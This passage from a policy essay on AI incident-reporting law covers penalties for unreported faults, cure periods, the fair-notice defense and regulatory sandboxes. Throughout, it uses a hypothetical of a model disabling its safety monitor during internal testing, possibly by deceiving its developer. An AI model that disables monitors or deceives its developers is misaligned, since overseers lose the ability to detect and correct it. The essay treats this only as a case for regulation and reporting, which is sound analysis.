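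The penalty needed to make a developer look for faults can be more than twice the penalty needed to make it report faults it already knows about. Suppose a developer has a $10 million fault, F is $40 million, and reporters get full credit. The detection probability is 20% if the developer reads its test logs and 10% if it doesn't. A developer that reads the logs is just willing to report, because reporting costs $10 million and staying silent has the same expected cost (20% of $50 million). If it never reads them, its expected cost is 10% of $50 million, or $5 million. F would have to be at least $90 million to remove the advantage of not reading the logs, even if reading them costs nothing.

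The main economic argument for cure periods is that they discourage developers less from reading their own logs. For a developer that plans to stay silent about any problem it finds, reading its logs raises its expected cost from $1 million to $2 million if it has a right to cure. Under immediate enforcement with a $40 million fine and no credit for self-reporting, the increase is from $5 million to $10 million.

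*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen 1994) identified circumstances in which no fine, however large, would persuade a company to monitor its employees. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) gives an example. Without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authority detects one violation in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law but the authority detects half of the violations, so the company expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. Monitoring prevents two violations but leaves the company worse off. A larger fine doesn't change this, because it raises the expected fines in the same proportion whether or not the company monitors.

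The company does better if monitoring cuts the violations to two and raises detection to only one in three. It would then expect to pay two-thirds of a fine instead of a whole one. But saving a third of a fine is a small reward for preventing three violations, given the benefit to everyone else. The example fits AI models only loosely, because employees who are monitored behave better for fear of getting caught. Monitoring a model reduces violations mainly if the developer uses what it learns to repair the model, so a developer could discover many problems without preventing any violations.

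Arlen and Kraakman propose tying part of the penalty to whether the company monitored properly, investigated and reported. A company that did all three would still pay something for the harm, but much less than one that didn't. Courts would have to decide how much monitoring is enough, which is difficult in a field without settled methods. Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a badly specified duty to monitor produces some monitoring, while a plain fine may produce none. California creates a duty of this kind by penalizing a developer that fails to follow its own framework, though the developer writes much of the duty itself.

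A regulator often can't see how hard a company looked, so Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest judging by signs it can see. One is how the authority found the violation. If an internal memo gave the company away, somebody inside was probably investigating, and the fine should be lower. In their example, investigating doubles the detection probability from 15% to 30%, and revealing documents turn up in 70% of the cases against companies that investigated but only 20% of the others. A fine of eight times the harm where there is no document, and a much smaller one where there is, makes the expected fine equal to the harm whether the company looked or not. (The article gives the smaller fine as one-third of the harm, but the sums work only with four-thirds.)

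They also propose an extra fine for any fault that the company would have fixed if it had known about it. This reverses the usual practice of punishing a company more severely for a violation it knew about. It would remove the advantage a developer gains by not reading its logs. However, the regulator would need to know what the repair would have cost, and developers know that much better than anyone else.

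Disclosure also suggests that a company has looked for problems, which is another reason to reward it. But Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that companies may report moderate faults to draw attention away from serious ones. An authority that rewarded each report without checking what the company had left out would encourage this.

### Where the condition is too simple

The engineer who found the disabled monitor did not know whether it was reportable, but the condition assumes no such doubt. If the developer's lawyers think there is only an even chance that silence is a violation, the developer will count only half of F, and the penalty needed for a $10 million fault rises from $40 million to $80 million. Kaplow and Shavell note that some offenders never realize they have done anything wrong, such as a company that doesn't know a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. No fine or discount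 will make that company report, but clearer rules might.

K may also depend on who discloses the fault. Customers are likely to forgive a developer that announces a fault and its repair more readily than one that hid the fault for a year. Suppose reporting costs $6 million and exposure after concealment costs $30 million. If the probability of detection is 20%, concealment also has an expected cost of $6 million, so the company is willing to report even if F is zero. The proof that a universal cure right never leads to reports holds only if the fault costs the company the same amount whether the company reports it or is caught hiding it. Arlen and Kraakman observe that markets may punish a company that detects wrongdoing and hides it, for example when its customers are the victims. That pressure is probably weaker for a fault found in an internal test, which has hurt no customer. Confidential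 reporting, which all three state laws provide to some degree, could lower the cost of reporting in those cases.

Finally, individuals within a company may have their own reasons to report. Managers may do so because they think it is right, or because a statute makes them personally liable for staying silent. Employees may go to the authority themselves, and Arlen and Kraakman mention laws that pay them to do so. Suppose ten people have seen the logs, each has a 5% chance of telling the authority, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one tells is about 40%, and the penalty needed for a $10 million fault falls to about $15 million. A developer can lower that chance by letting fewer people read the logs, but then fewer people will notice when a model disables its monitor.

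## How clear must a rule be before a firm can be punished under it?

American courts let the government punish a firm only if the firm could have worked out beforehand what the rule required. The rule doesn't have to be precise. Courts have enforced terms as broad as "unfair" and "investment contract" against companies that said they were surprised. Courts are less tolerant when an agency changes its reading of a rule and applies the new reading to past conduct.

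The developer that stayed silent about a disabled monitor could use this defense if a state sued it. If the defense succeeded, the developer would normally avoid the penalty for its past silence but would still have to report such events in future.

### A change of policy at the FCC

The requirement that laws be clear comes from the Due Process Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which limits the federal government, and that of the Fourteenth, which places the same limit on the states. The leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012). The Court said laws must be clear so that people know what is required of them and can act accordingly, and so that officials have enough guidance not to enforce the law arbitrarily.

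In 2001, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, issued guidance under which a fleeting sexual reference was less likely to count as indecent. In 2002 and 2003, Fox broadcast two awards shows in which celebrities briefly swore, and ABC showed about seven seconds of nudity in a police drama. The FCC decided in 2004 that even a single expletive could be indecent and applied the new policy to the earlier broadcasts. It fined 45 ABC stations $27,500 each, about $1.24 million in total.

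The Court set aside the orders against both networks. The government had cited a 1960 remark that televising nudes "might well raise a serious question". The Court considered this too isolated and ambiguous to support a fine of over $1 million, especially because the FCC had since treated 30 seconds of nude buttocks as "very brief" and not indecent in context.

The Court ruled for Fox even though Fox had paid no fine and the FCC promised not to hold the broadcasts against it later. The FCC still had the legal power to consider past offenses when it set future fines, and an official finding of indecency could damage Fox's reputation with viewers and advertisers. A promise of leniency therefore doesn't make up for an unclear rule. If an attorney general won a finding against an AI developer under an unclear provision and then waived the fine, the developer could raise the same objection.

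The Court left the FCC free to keep or change its policy for future broadcasts.

### What the defense removes

The phrase lawyers quote most often, "ascertainable certainty", is associated with *General Electric Co. v. EPA*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1995. General Electric drained toxic chemicals called PCBs from old electrical transformers, rinsed the transformers with solvent, and distilled the used solvent to recycle some of it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) read its rules to require the company to burn all of the solvent, and fined it $25,000.

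The court accepted the EPA's interpretation as permissible but canceled the fine. Its test was whether a firm acting in good faith could read the regulations and the agency's other public statements and identify, with ascertainable certainty, the standard the agency expected it to meet. General Electric could not, given that its own interpretation was reasonable and the agency had struggled to settle on one.

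The same court had reached a similar result in an earlier case about the disposal of PCBs. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Rollins Envtl. Servs. (NJ) v. EPA*, explains that the judges deferred to the EPA's interpretation even though they found the rule confusing and the company's reading less strained than the agency's. The violation stood because the company had not raised lack of notice as a defense to liability, but the judges struck down the $25,000 penalty because the EPA itself had been unsure what the rule meant. In General Electric's case, the court canceled both the finding of liability and the fine, though the EPA's interpretation continued to apply in both cases.

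A firm can do even better if the court refuses to accept the agency's interpretation at all. The U.S. Supreme Court (2012) refused to accept the Labor Department's in *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham*, in which two former sales representatives sued a drug company for overtime pay. The company had classified them as "outside salesmen", who are exempt from overtime. The department first announced that such representatives were not exempt in a 2009 brief in a similar case, and it changed its reasoning after the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Christopher*.

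Courts at that time usually deferred to an agency's interpretation of its own regulation. The Court declined to do so here because the new interpretation would have caused "unfair surprise" by imposing potentially massive liability for conduct that came well before it. Drug companies had classified these employees the same way for decades, and by then there were about 90,000 of them. The department had never brought an enforcement action over the practice, and the Court inferred from this "conspicuous inaction" that the department had thought it lawful. The Court then interpreted the regulation for itself and ruled for the company, which did not have to reclassify the employees.

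### How this differs from a right to cure

A firm that breaks a clear rule, such as a filing deadline, can't defend itself by claiming it lacked fair notice, but a right to cure would still protect it.

In the opposite case, a firm that broke an unclear rule can use the fair-notice defense without fixing anything or filing a report. But it has to persuade a court, which may take years and cost more than the fine. The defense also tends to work only once for each unclear point, because other companies can learn what the rule means from the ruling that excuses the first. A right to cure is available to every company that makes the same mistake.

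A cure period answers much of the fairness objection to an unclear rule, because the authority has to explain what it thinks the company did wrong before it can seek a penalty. The fairness argument for a cure period is therefore strong for terms that nobody has yet interpreted, but weak for a plain filing deadline. A legislature that chooses immediate enforcement gives up the safeguard of an advance explanation, so it has more reason to write clear rules or give companies another way to learn what they mean, such as published guidance or no-action letters.

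### Cryptocurrency and hacked hotels

The most thorough recent tests of the defense are cryptocurrency cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) argued that many digital tokens were "investment contracts", a kind of security that sellers must register. In *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court had defined an investment contract as an investment of money in a common enterprise with profits to come from the efforts of others. Companies replied that nobody could have known how a test from 1946 would apply to tokens.

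Ripple, which sold a token called XRP, accused the SEC of sending mixed signals. It said that an SEC official had declared in 2018 that bitcoin and ether were not securities, and that when a trading platform asked SEC staff about XRP in 2019, they did not say it was a security. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Ripple Labs Inc. et al* (2022), a federal judge in New York refused to throw out this defense at an early stage. But the judge also noted that it is harder for businesses to win, because courts tolerate more vagueness in laws that carry civil rather than criminal penalties and in economic regulation, where businesses can be expected to look up the law before they act.

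The same judge rejected the defense the following year for Ripple's sales to institutions, in a ruling reproduced in HackerNoon's *SEC v. Ripple Court Rejects Defendants' Fair Notice and Vagueness Defenses* (2023). The judge held that the 1946 test and the later cases applying it gave enough notice, and that the SEC had no duty to warn each company or industry. The judge found Ripple's other sales lawful and so did not decide whether the defense would have covered them, but noted in a footnote that the SEC's theories about those sales were potentially inconsistent with its earlier cases. The decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district, as the law firm Patterson Belknap's *SEC v. Ripple Labs* points out.

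In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase, Inc. et al*, another New York judge rejected the defense in 2024, partly because of what Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, had itself published. In 2016 Coinbase posted a document on its website explaining how to apply the legal test for whether a token is a security. Its 2018 application form asked token issuers for information relevant to the test. In 2019 it helped found an industry council that turned the test into a list of yes-or-no questions. The SEC had also issued a report in 2017 and guidance in 2019. The judge concluded that Coinbase "can hardly claim to have lacked notice" that the test might apply and that the SEC could sue.

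In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Payward, Inc., et al* (2025), a federal judge in the Northern District of California was more receptive to Kraken, a rival exchange. Kraken admitted knowing that the 1946 test applied, but argued that it couldn't have known whether trades on its platform would meet it. The judge let the defense continue because the SEC had not shown that an ordinary company in Kraken's position would have understood that those trades were investment contracts.

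The New York judge thus required only that a company know it might be sued, while the California judge asked whether it could have predicted the outcome. Part of the difference is procedural. Coinbase had asked for an early ruling in its favor, so the court assumed that the SEC's allegations were true. In the Kraken case the SEC made the request, so the court assumed that Kraken's allegations were true. The SEC dropped both suits in 2025, before there was a final ruling on the defense in either case.

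Data security is a closer parallel to AI, since the technology changes quickly and legislators can't list every precaution. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment details of more than 600,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Wyndham under a statute that bans "unfair" business practices but doesn't mention data security. Wyndham replied that the agency had never told companies what security it expected.

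In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the hotel group's argument that it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" what the law required. The court held that this standard applies when judges defer to an agency's interpretation. Here the judges would interpret the statute themselves, so Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant. The statute called for weighing a practice's harm to consumers against its benefits, and after hackers broke in a second time, Wyndham could have guessed that its practices would fail that test.

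The SEC relied on *Wyndham* against Kraken, but the Northern District of California distinguished the cases because Wyndham had complained of too little guidance and Kraken of contradictory guidance. Contradictory guidance therefore seems to help a defendant more than no guidance does. An attorney general who took this literally might decide that it is safest not to publish any guidance.

### After Chevron

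Until 2024, federal courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, a practice called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means.

This should make outcomes like General Electric's less common in disputes over statutes. If a court finds an agency's interpretation unconvincing, it can reject it, so the company has broken no rule and doesn't need the defense. If the court agrees with the agency, the company is in Wyndham's position and can argue only that the statute itself gave too little notice. Companies can therefore challenge an agency's interpretation of a statute more effectively, but may find it harder to argue that they lacked notice of what the statute meant. *General Electric* and *Christopher* both concerned an agency's interpretation of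 its own regulations. Courts may still defer to such interpretations in some cases, though the Supreme Court narrowed that practice in 2019.

Two executive orders from 2025 also discourage federal penalties under doubtful rules. One, from February, told agencies to give low priority to enforcing regulations that rest on anything other than the best reading of a statute. The other, from May, discouraged criminal prosecution for regulatory offenses when people did not know their conduct was unlawful. Neither order binds a state attorney general, so neither protects a developer under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

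Fair notice has little bearing on two of the federal government's actions on AI in 2026. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes an executive order that called for a program to test models' hacking abilities before release, but the program was voluntary, so companies couldn't violate it. The paper also describes how, in June, the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, with no due process for the company. Fair notice limits punishment for past conduct, so it would not have stopped the government from suddenly restricting what Anthropic did next.

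### What the doctrine does to conduct

Supporters of the doctrine can argue that it pushes agencies to explain their rules. In *Christopher*, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that deferring to agencies may encourage them to write vague regulations and interpret them later as they see fit. An agency that loses penalties over unclear rules has a reason to write clearer ones. Mintz (2016), in *Development of New EPA Regulations in an Era of Scarcity*, observes that the EPA may be unable to enforce ambiguous rules or may have a weaker position in settlement talks. Explaining rules can also help an agency in court, as the SEC's published guidance helped it defeat the defense in the Coinbase case.

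The EPA issued new PCB rules after losing to General Electric, but it had started rewriting them before the ruling, so the rewrite is weak evidence for this view. In a later case, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted that the EPA first sought comments on sweeping changes in June 1991, proposed new rules in December 1994 and issued the final version in June 1998. The proposal came five months before the General Electric ruling, though the ruling may have influenced the final text. Companies waited seven years from the first request for comments to the final rules.

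A company also cannot easily use the fair notice principle to make an agency write rules. Coinbase tried by petitioning the SEC for regulations on digital assets and then challenging its refusal. An appeals court ordered the SEC to explain the refusal better. But it also held that a company should raise fair notice as a defense against enforcement, according to the summary in the Northern District of California's Kraken ruling.

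The objection to the doctrine is that it rewards firms for not asking what a rule means. A company that asks the agency may get an answer it doesn't like, and then it can no longer plausibly claim surprise. In principle this shouldn't matter, because the test is objective, and the Ripple court noted that judges don't ask whether a particular company actually received a warning. Yet the Coinbase judge counted the company's own analyses against it. A lawyer at another company could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to write such analyses, much as a developer may prefer not to read its test logs. Avoiding them might not help, though, since the SEC's public guidance could have defeated Coinbase's defense even if the company had written nothing.

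There is little evidence for either view, because these opinions record who won but little about what agencies and companies did afterwards. The closest evidence on behavior comes from the FCC case. As the U.S. Supreme Court recounted, an appeals court had found "ample evidence" that the vague indecency policy deterred broadcasters from airing lawful programs. That finding is about vague rules, which the fair-notice defense is supposed to discourage, and it may not apply to reporting duties. A nervous developer may file a report that the law didn't require, which harms the public much less than losing a program it might have wanted, and might even be useful.

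### "Catastrophic risk" and "reasonable belief"

California's definition of catastrophic risk quantifies the harm, for example as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, but the risk of that harm need only be "foreseeable and material". The provision on deceptive models also requires a materially higher risk, and there is no accepted method for calculating how much a disabled monitor in an internal test raises it. Bullock, who supports incident reporting, loosely describes the reportable events as including a model that "does something scary that seems catastrophic-risk-ish". That is a fair summary for a general reader, but a company facing a $1 million fine would want a more precise definition.

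A fair-notice defense depends on whether the rule is clear, not on whether the facts are hard to prove. In the FCC case, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that a rule is vague when it is unclear which fact the government has to prove, and that a fact may be hard to prove even under a clear rule. Whether the model disabled the monitor by deceiving its developer is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer from the logs. A firm would have a better basis for the defense in disputing how large an increase in risk counts as "material", because that is a question about what the law requires.

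"Reasonable belief", which starts the reporting period in New York and Illinois, is probably less vulnerable, because courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness. But the belief must be that a critical safety incident has occurred, and a developer could still argue that the definition of an incident is unclear because it raises the same doubts about risk.

A court probably wouldn't strike down these laws entirely as too vague, because they regulate businesses and carry civil penalties. A developer would have a better chance of arguing that a law is too vague as applied to a borderline incident, particularly before any court or agency has interpreted the terms. But *Wyndham* suggests that a developer shouldn't count on the stricter test of ascertainable certainty, because the state attorneys general have to sue in court, where a judge will interpret the statute directly.

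Even a modest chance that a lack-of-notice defense will succeed weakens a developer's incentive to report. In the earlier example of a $10 million fault, the penalty for silence had to reach $40 million before the developer would report. If the developer thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a court would find a violation but cancel the penalty for lack of notice, the penalty has to reach about $53 million. If it also thinks there is only an even chance that the event was reportable, the penalty has to reach about $107 million. Early guidance from the state would lower both figures without any change in the maximum fine.

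Delayed enforcement would strengthen the defense. If attorneys general overlooked unreported test incidents for ten years and then sued over one, a developer could cite the Labor Department's long inaction in *Christopher*.

### The advantage of a vague framework

A developer accused of breaking its own frontier AI framework has a much weaker claim to surprise than Coinbase had, because the developer wrote and published the standard itself and can revise it. Coinbase lost partly because it had published an explanation of a test that someone else wrote.

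This gives the developer a reason to promise as little as possible. Suppose one company's framework says that if a model disables a monitor, the company will suspend internal use of that model within 24 hours and won't resume until an outside reviewer has examined the logs. Another company's framework says it will "take appropriate steps in response to concerning behavior". If both companies find that a model has disabled a monitor and keep using it for a week, the first has clearly broken its framework and owes a penalty. The second can argue that it took steps it considered appropriate. The attorney general would struggle to prove any violation, so the second company doesn't need the fair-notice defense.

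Bullock cites xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, as an example of a developer with a thin framework. xAI complies with California's law by publishing a "barebones" document that describes its safety practices in cursory and general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way under that law to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors typically do.

This doesn't prove that xAI kept its framework short to avoid penalties, and Bullock doesn't claim that it did. Its competitors wrote more under the same law, so other motives must matter too. Detailed commitments may reassure customers, investors, or safety-minded employees. The $1 million cap on fines also makes the legal incentive to be vague weaker than it would be under a harsher law. But if legislators raised the fines for breaking a framework without setting a minimum for what it must contain, they would strengthen the incentive to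 write less.

A right to cure would reduce that incentive, because a company could make a specific promise and correct an occasional lapse without a penalty. At least for frameworks, this is a better argument for cure periods than unfair surprise. But a company might treat a promise it can break without a penalty as little more than a statement of intent.

Regulators could instead require more detail. Bullock favors this approach as it appears in the Great American AI Act. That discussion draft, by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, predates the FRONTIER Act and would let the Commerce Department set the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks. New York's financial regulator also has some rulemaking power, but Bullock doubts that a state agency could regulate California software companies with the same rigor.

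If the law set minimum standards, fair notice would again be in dispute, because a company would be judged against rules it did not write. Illinois already has this problem because it requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Bullock considers such requirements too vague to guarantee a working system. Auditors in this field have not yet agreed on standards, so a developer accused of commissioning an inadequate audit would have a stronger fair-notice defense than one accused of breaking its own framework.

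## What do regulators get in return for no-action letters and sandboxes?

A firm that can't tell whether a rule covers its plans can ask the regulator before it acts. To get a no-action letter or a place in a sandbox, it has to explain how its product works and what could go wrong. In return, the regulator gives up some of its freedom to punish. Researchers have measured what firms gain, mainly easier access to investors' money. Regulators have gained detailed accounts of new products, often from firms that already believed they were complying. They have learned less about unexpected faults, which a regulator of frontier AI most needs to hear about.

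### How the SEC handles a request

A firm starts the process at the SEC by sending a letter, usually written by its lawyers. The SEC's *Division of Investment Management Submission Form for No-Action and Interpretive Letters* requires applicants to name the companies and people involved, include all the necessary facts and keep to the specific problem. The staff does not answer hypothetical questions. If a firm wants to stay anonymous for now, its lawyer can give the lawyer's own name instead.

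The staff then decides whether to reply, though no statute requires it to. If it grants the request, it states that it would not recommend enforcement action on the facts the firm described, according to the SEC's investor guide *No-Action Letters*. Under the eCFR rule *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*, the SEC makes the request and the reply public, though a firm can ask for a delay of up to 120 days.

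In a no-action letter, the staff state what they will recommend, so the commissioners can still decide to sue. Courts and private plaintiffs can ignore the letter, and the staff can change their position later. Other firms can sometimes rely on it too, if their circumstances are substantially similar.

These limits give the firm a strong reason to be candid. If it leaves out an awkward fact, the letter won't cover its actual product, and it will have disclosed its plans to the regulator without gaining protection. The regulator gets a fairly complete account of a product without investigating, and publishing the letter lets competitors use the answer.

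### Why the SEC stopped answering some requests

SEC Rule 14a-8 requires a company to put certain shareholder proposals to a vote at its annual meeting. Companies that wanted to leave a proposal out would ask the SEC's staff to confirm that they would not object, and the staff used to receive many of these requests.

The SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) describes how the staff withdrew from this in two steps. In November 2025 the staff stopped assessing companies' reasons, except where a company argued that a proposal was improper under state law. A company could still get a letter by declaring, without qualification, that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out. The staff would reply that it did not object, relying only on that declaration, so it gave companies reassurance and learned almost nothing in return.

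In August 2026 the staff stopped sending those letters as well. It wanted to spend its time reviewing securities filings and considered the existing guidance extensive enough. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, had already called the staff's involvement "unnecessary", according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Fully Withdraws from Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal No-Action Process*. Because a rule still requires companies to notify the SEC whenever they exclude a proposal, the agency gets the information without giving anything in return. A no-action letter is worth more to a regulator when it brings in information that no rule requires, such as a developer's account of a fault that falls short of a critical safety incident.

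Over the same period, the SEC staff became more generous to cryptocurrency firms. In September 2025 they told the DoubleZero Foundation that it could distribute its token in the way it had described without registering the token. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Relief for DePIN DoubleZero* lists only three earlier letters of this kind. In November the staff sent a letter to Fuse, an energy company with its own token. Latham & Watkins represented Fuse, and the firm's *SEC Staff Issues No-Action Letter for Fuse Crypto Token* (2025) notes that the staff gave no legal analysis. Other companies therefore know that one arrangement was acceptable but not which of its features mattered, so the safest course is to copy all of them.

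In September 2026, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, issued a broader letter. It covers providers of passive software as a group, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Frees Non-Custodial Software Developers From Broker Rules* (2026). Such a letter helps firms that never applied, but those firms give the regulator no information about themselves in return.

### The letter to Upstart

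The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, gave its first no-action letter to Upstart, an online lending platform that was effectively an AI company. Upstart's model helps banks decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. Besides credit scores and income, the model used information such as where applicants had studied and worked.

The legal risk was discrimination. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as the CFPB then applied it, a lender could break the law unintentionally if a neutral-looking model put a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage, which is known as disparate impact. Upstart's *Request for a No-Action Letter* (2017) accepted that the general principles were clear but argued that nobody knew what testing would satisfy them. The uncertainty had made it hard to raise capital and had discouraged the company from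 marketing its loans more widely.

In return, Upstart promised to test the model for discrimination, share the results with the bureau and hand over the underlying data on request. It would compare the model's decisions with those of a model that ignored education and employment, and break down the differences by race, sex, age and income. It would also tell the bureau before making any new variable eligible for use, and report any government investigation or private lawsuit over its loans. According to its later renewal application, it sent the bureau information about the model every quarter.

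The no-action letter gave Upstart only weak protection. The CFPB (2017) stated that its staff had "no present intention" to recommend action under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act over the model as Upstart had described it. The letter ran for three years and did not bind the bureau, which could revoke it at any time. If Upstart's facts were wrong or it broke a commitment, the letter automatically stopped applying and the staff could pursue past conduct. Before revoking the letter, the staff planned to tell Upstart why and let it respond. This resembles the notice in notice-and-cure, but the bureau did not promise that a correction would keep the letter in force.

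When the CFPB announced the letter, it said it hoped to learn how such models affect access to credit. In 2019 it reported that Upstart's model had approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at interest rates 16% lower (Reg Report, *Bureau asserts use of 'alternative data' by one firm reaped benefits*, 2019). In its renewal application, Upstart (2020) gave the same approval figure for 2018 and said rates were 3.57 percentage points lower. (The two figures for rates agree if rates under the traditional model averaged about 22%.) For 2019, it reported 44% more approvals and rates 4.79 points lower.

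These comparisons are less impressive than they look, because the "traditional model" was a hypothetical one that Upstart built from its own approximation of the variables ordinary lenders use. The figures suggest that extra data helped many borrowers, but they do not show that those borrowers would have fared worse at an actual bank. The legal question in the letter was also about differences between groups, which overall approval rates do not measure.

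Outsiders learned more about that question from a separate, private agreement. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a report criticizing lenders' use of educational data, and several senators wrote to Upstart about it. That December, Upstart agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax test its model independently.

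Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) reports no quantitative evidence that any variable was a close stand-in for race, national origin, sex or age. However, it found statistically and practically significant differences in approval rates that disadvantaged Black applicants. Such differences are common in credit models and do not prove a violation, but the monitor's method requires the lender to respond by looking for a less discriminatory model that would still serve its business needs. The monitor believed it had probably found such a model.

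Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but they disagreed about how accurate an alternative model had to be. The monitor thought an alternative was good enough if its accuracy was within the existing model's margin of uncertainty. Upstart objected that this would make its lending less accurate. The monitor conceded that a court might require an alternative to match the existing model's measured performance exactly, but warned that lenders would then rarely have to adopt one. After seven years of Upstart testing its model for a regulator or an outside monitor, it was still unclear what the law required.

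### Why Upstart left, and what the bureau does now

The CFPB's second letter, issued in November 2020, required Upstart to give notice before making significant changes to its model. In April 2022, Upstart notified the bureau that it wanted to add many new variables, which the bureau needed time to study. According to the CFPB, Upstart asked to end the letter instead. The bureau agreed on June 8, eight weeks after the notice.

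Upstart gave a slightly different account. It said it needed to keep its risk models up to date while the economy was changing rapidly, and added that the bureau was already turning away from arrangements with individual companies. Both accounts may be true. In either case, Upstart valued the letter highly in 2017 but gave it up in 2022 to avoid waiting for a review. By then its bank partners were making 1.3 million loans a year, compared with about 80,000 in total when it first applied, so it may also have needed the reassurance less.

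The bureau then closed the programme and spent more than two years redesigning it. The CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025) criticized the old version for favoring individual firms. Other companies had models similar to Upstart's, but Upstart became a market leader after getting its letter, and some observers took the letter as an endorsement. Upstart had promised not to present it as one, and the letter may not have caused the company's growth. The bureau also found evidence that Payactiv, a paycheck-advance company in its sandbox, was misusing its approval in marketing. Payactiv gave up the approval after the bureau threatened to end it.

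Under the new policy, the bureau would not give a letter on any topic to only one firm. It would invite competitors to apply, publish each application for 60 days of comment and generally refuse applications from former CFPB lawyers. Recipients not already subject to the bureau's inspections would have to accept them. Letters would expire after two years, or sooner if the product changed materially without the bureau's approval.

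This policy lasted four months. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker* lists it and the matching sandbox policy as rescinded on May 12, 2025. The bureau withdrew them along with dozens of other guidance documents and said the withdrawal was not necessarily final, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

The bureau now prefers general rules. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Policy Update* (2026) reports that at a meeting in June 2026, an adviser to the bureau's director favored clear rulemaking over "regulation by enforcement" and said the bureau was still considering how to supervise financial firms' use of AI. In May, the bureau issued a rule on disparate impact that was due to take effect in July, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Releases 2026 Regulatory Agenda Detailing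 Planned Rulemakings* (2026). With a rule like this, every lender gets an answer on the issue that Upstart raised without having to open its model to the bureau, so the bureau loses that access, which it used to receive in exchange.

### What the British sandbox shows

A sandbox goes further than a no-action letter because the regulator watches the test as it happens. The best-studied example is the one Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) created for financial technology firms in 2015. A firm applies with a product and a testing plan, and if the FCA accepts the application, the firm tries the product on real customers for a limited time. Depending on the case, the FCA can give the firm a restricted licence, guidance on how the rules apply, a waiver or a no-action letter.

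In a study published by the Bank for International Settlements, Cornelli and co-authors tested whether entering the sandbox helped firms raise money. Firms that apply may be more promising than those that don't, and comparing the two groups directly would mislead. So the economists compared firms that entered early with firms that entered later, all of which the FCA had accepted. They also compared participants with similar firms that never took part.

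Entering a sandbox increased the amount of capital a firm raised by about 15% and its probability of raising any capital by about 50% in relative terms (from 10% to 15%, for example). Finextra's *Sandboxes help fintech startups raise money* links the result to the sandbox's purpose of reassuring investors who worry about regulation. This fits what Upstart told the CFPB about its trouble raising capital.

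The benefits may also reach firms outside the sandbox. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence of such positive externalities.

This is good evidence that firms benefit from a sandbox, and a regulator has to offer them some benefit if it wants them to disclose anything. But money raised measures only the firms' side of the exchange. It does not show whether participants later broke fewer rules, whether customers suffered less harm or whether the FCA learned anything it would have missed. Investors might value the FCA's approval even if the FCA never read a test report. Measuring the regulator's side would require counting the problems that participants reported during their tests and comparing them with what the FCA found at similar firms outside the sandbox.

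### Sandboxes for AI

Legislators have copied the idea for AI, with different terms.

| Programme | Length | Protection for the firm | What the regulator receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 12 months, with one possible extension | Negotiated; can include a cure period and reduced fines | Information set out in each agreement |
| Texas | Up to 36 months, with possible extensions | No penalties under the rules that the state waives | Quarterly reports on performance, risks and user feedback |
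| EU AI Act, Article 57 | Set in each testing plan | No fines under the act if the firm follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith | Supervision of the test, followed by a report on its results |
| Federal SANDBOX Act (bill) | Two years, renewable up to ten in total | Waiver or modification of federal regulations | Risk assessments in the application and reports of harm |

Utah's programme is the closest to notice-and-cure. Its 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company, and the agreement can set a cure period before any penalty. The company has to explain its product to get an agreement, so the state gets information in return for its leniency. Texas's general AI law gives every company a cure right, even if it discloses nothing.

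In January 2026, Utah announced one of these agreements with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for common drugs. Human doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system handles that class alone. The reviews should expose any frequent mistakes while a doctor can still correct each one, and they would be much stronger evidence than a report the company writes about itself three months later.

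Texas relies on such reports. A participant describes its system, the system's benefits and a plan for reducing risks, then reports every quarter on how the test is going. If a fault appears the day after a report, the schedule doesn't require the participant to report it for almost three months.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave each member state until August 2, 2026 to have at least one sandbox in operation. National authorities supervise the tests and can suspend them if they find a risk that can't be adequately reduced. Participants remain liable for damage they cause to others. A frontier developer may get little from a sandbox, because the European Commission, not national authorities, fines developers of general-purpose models.

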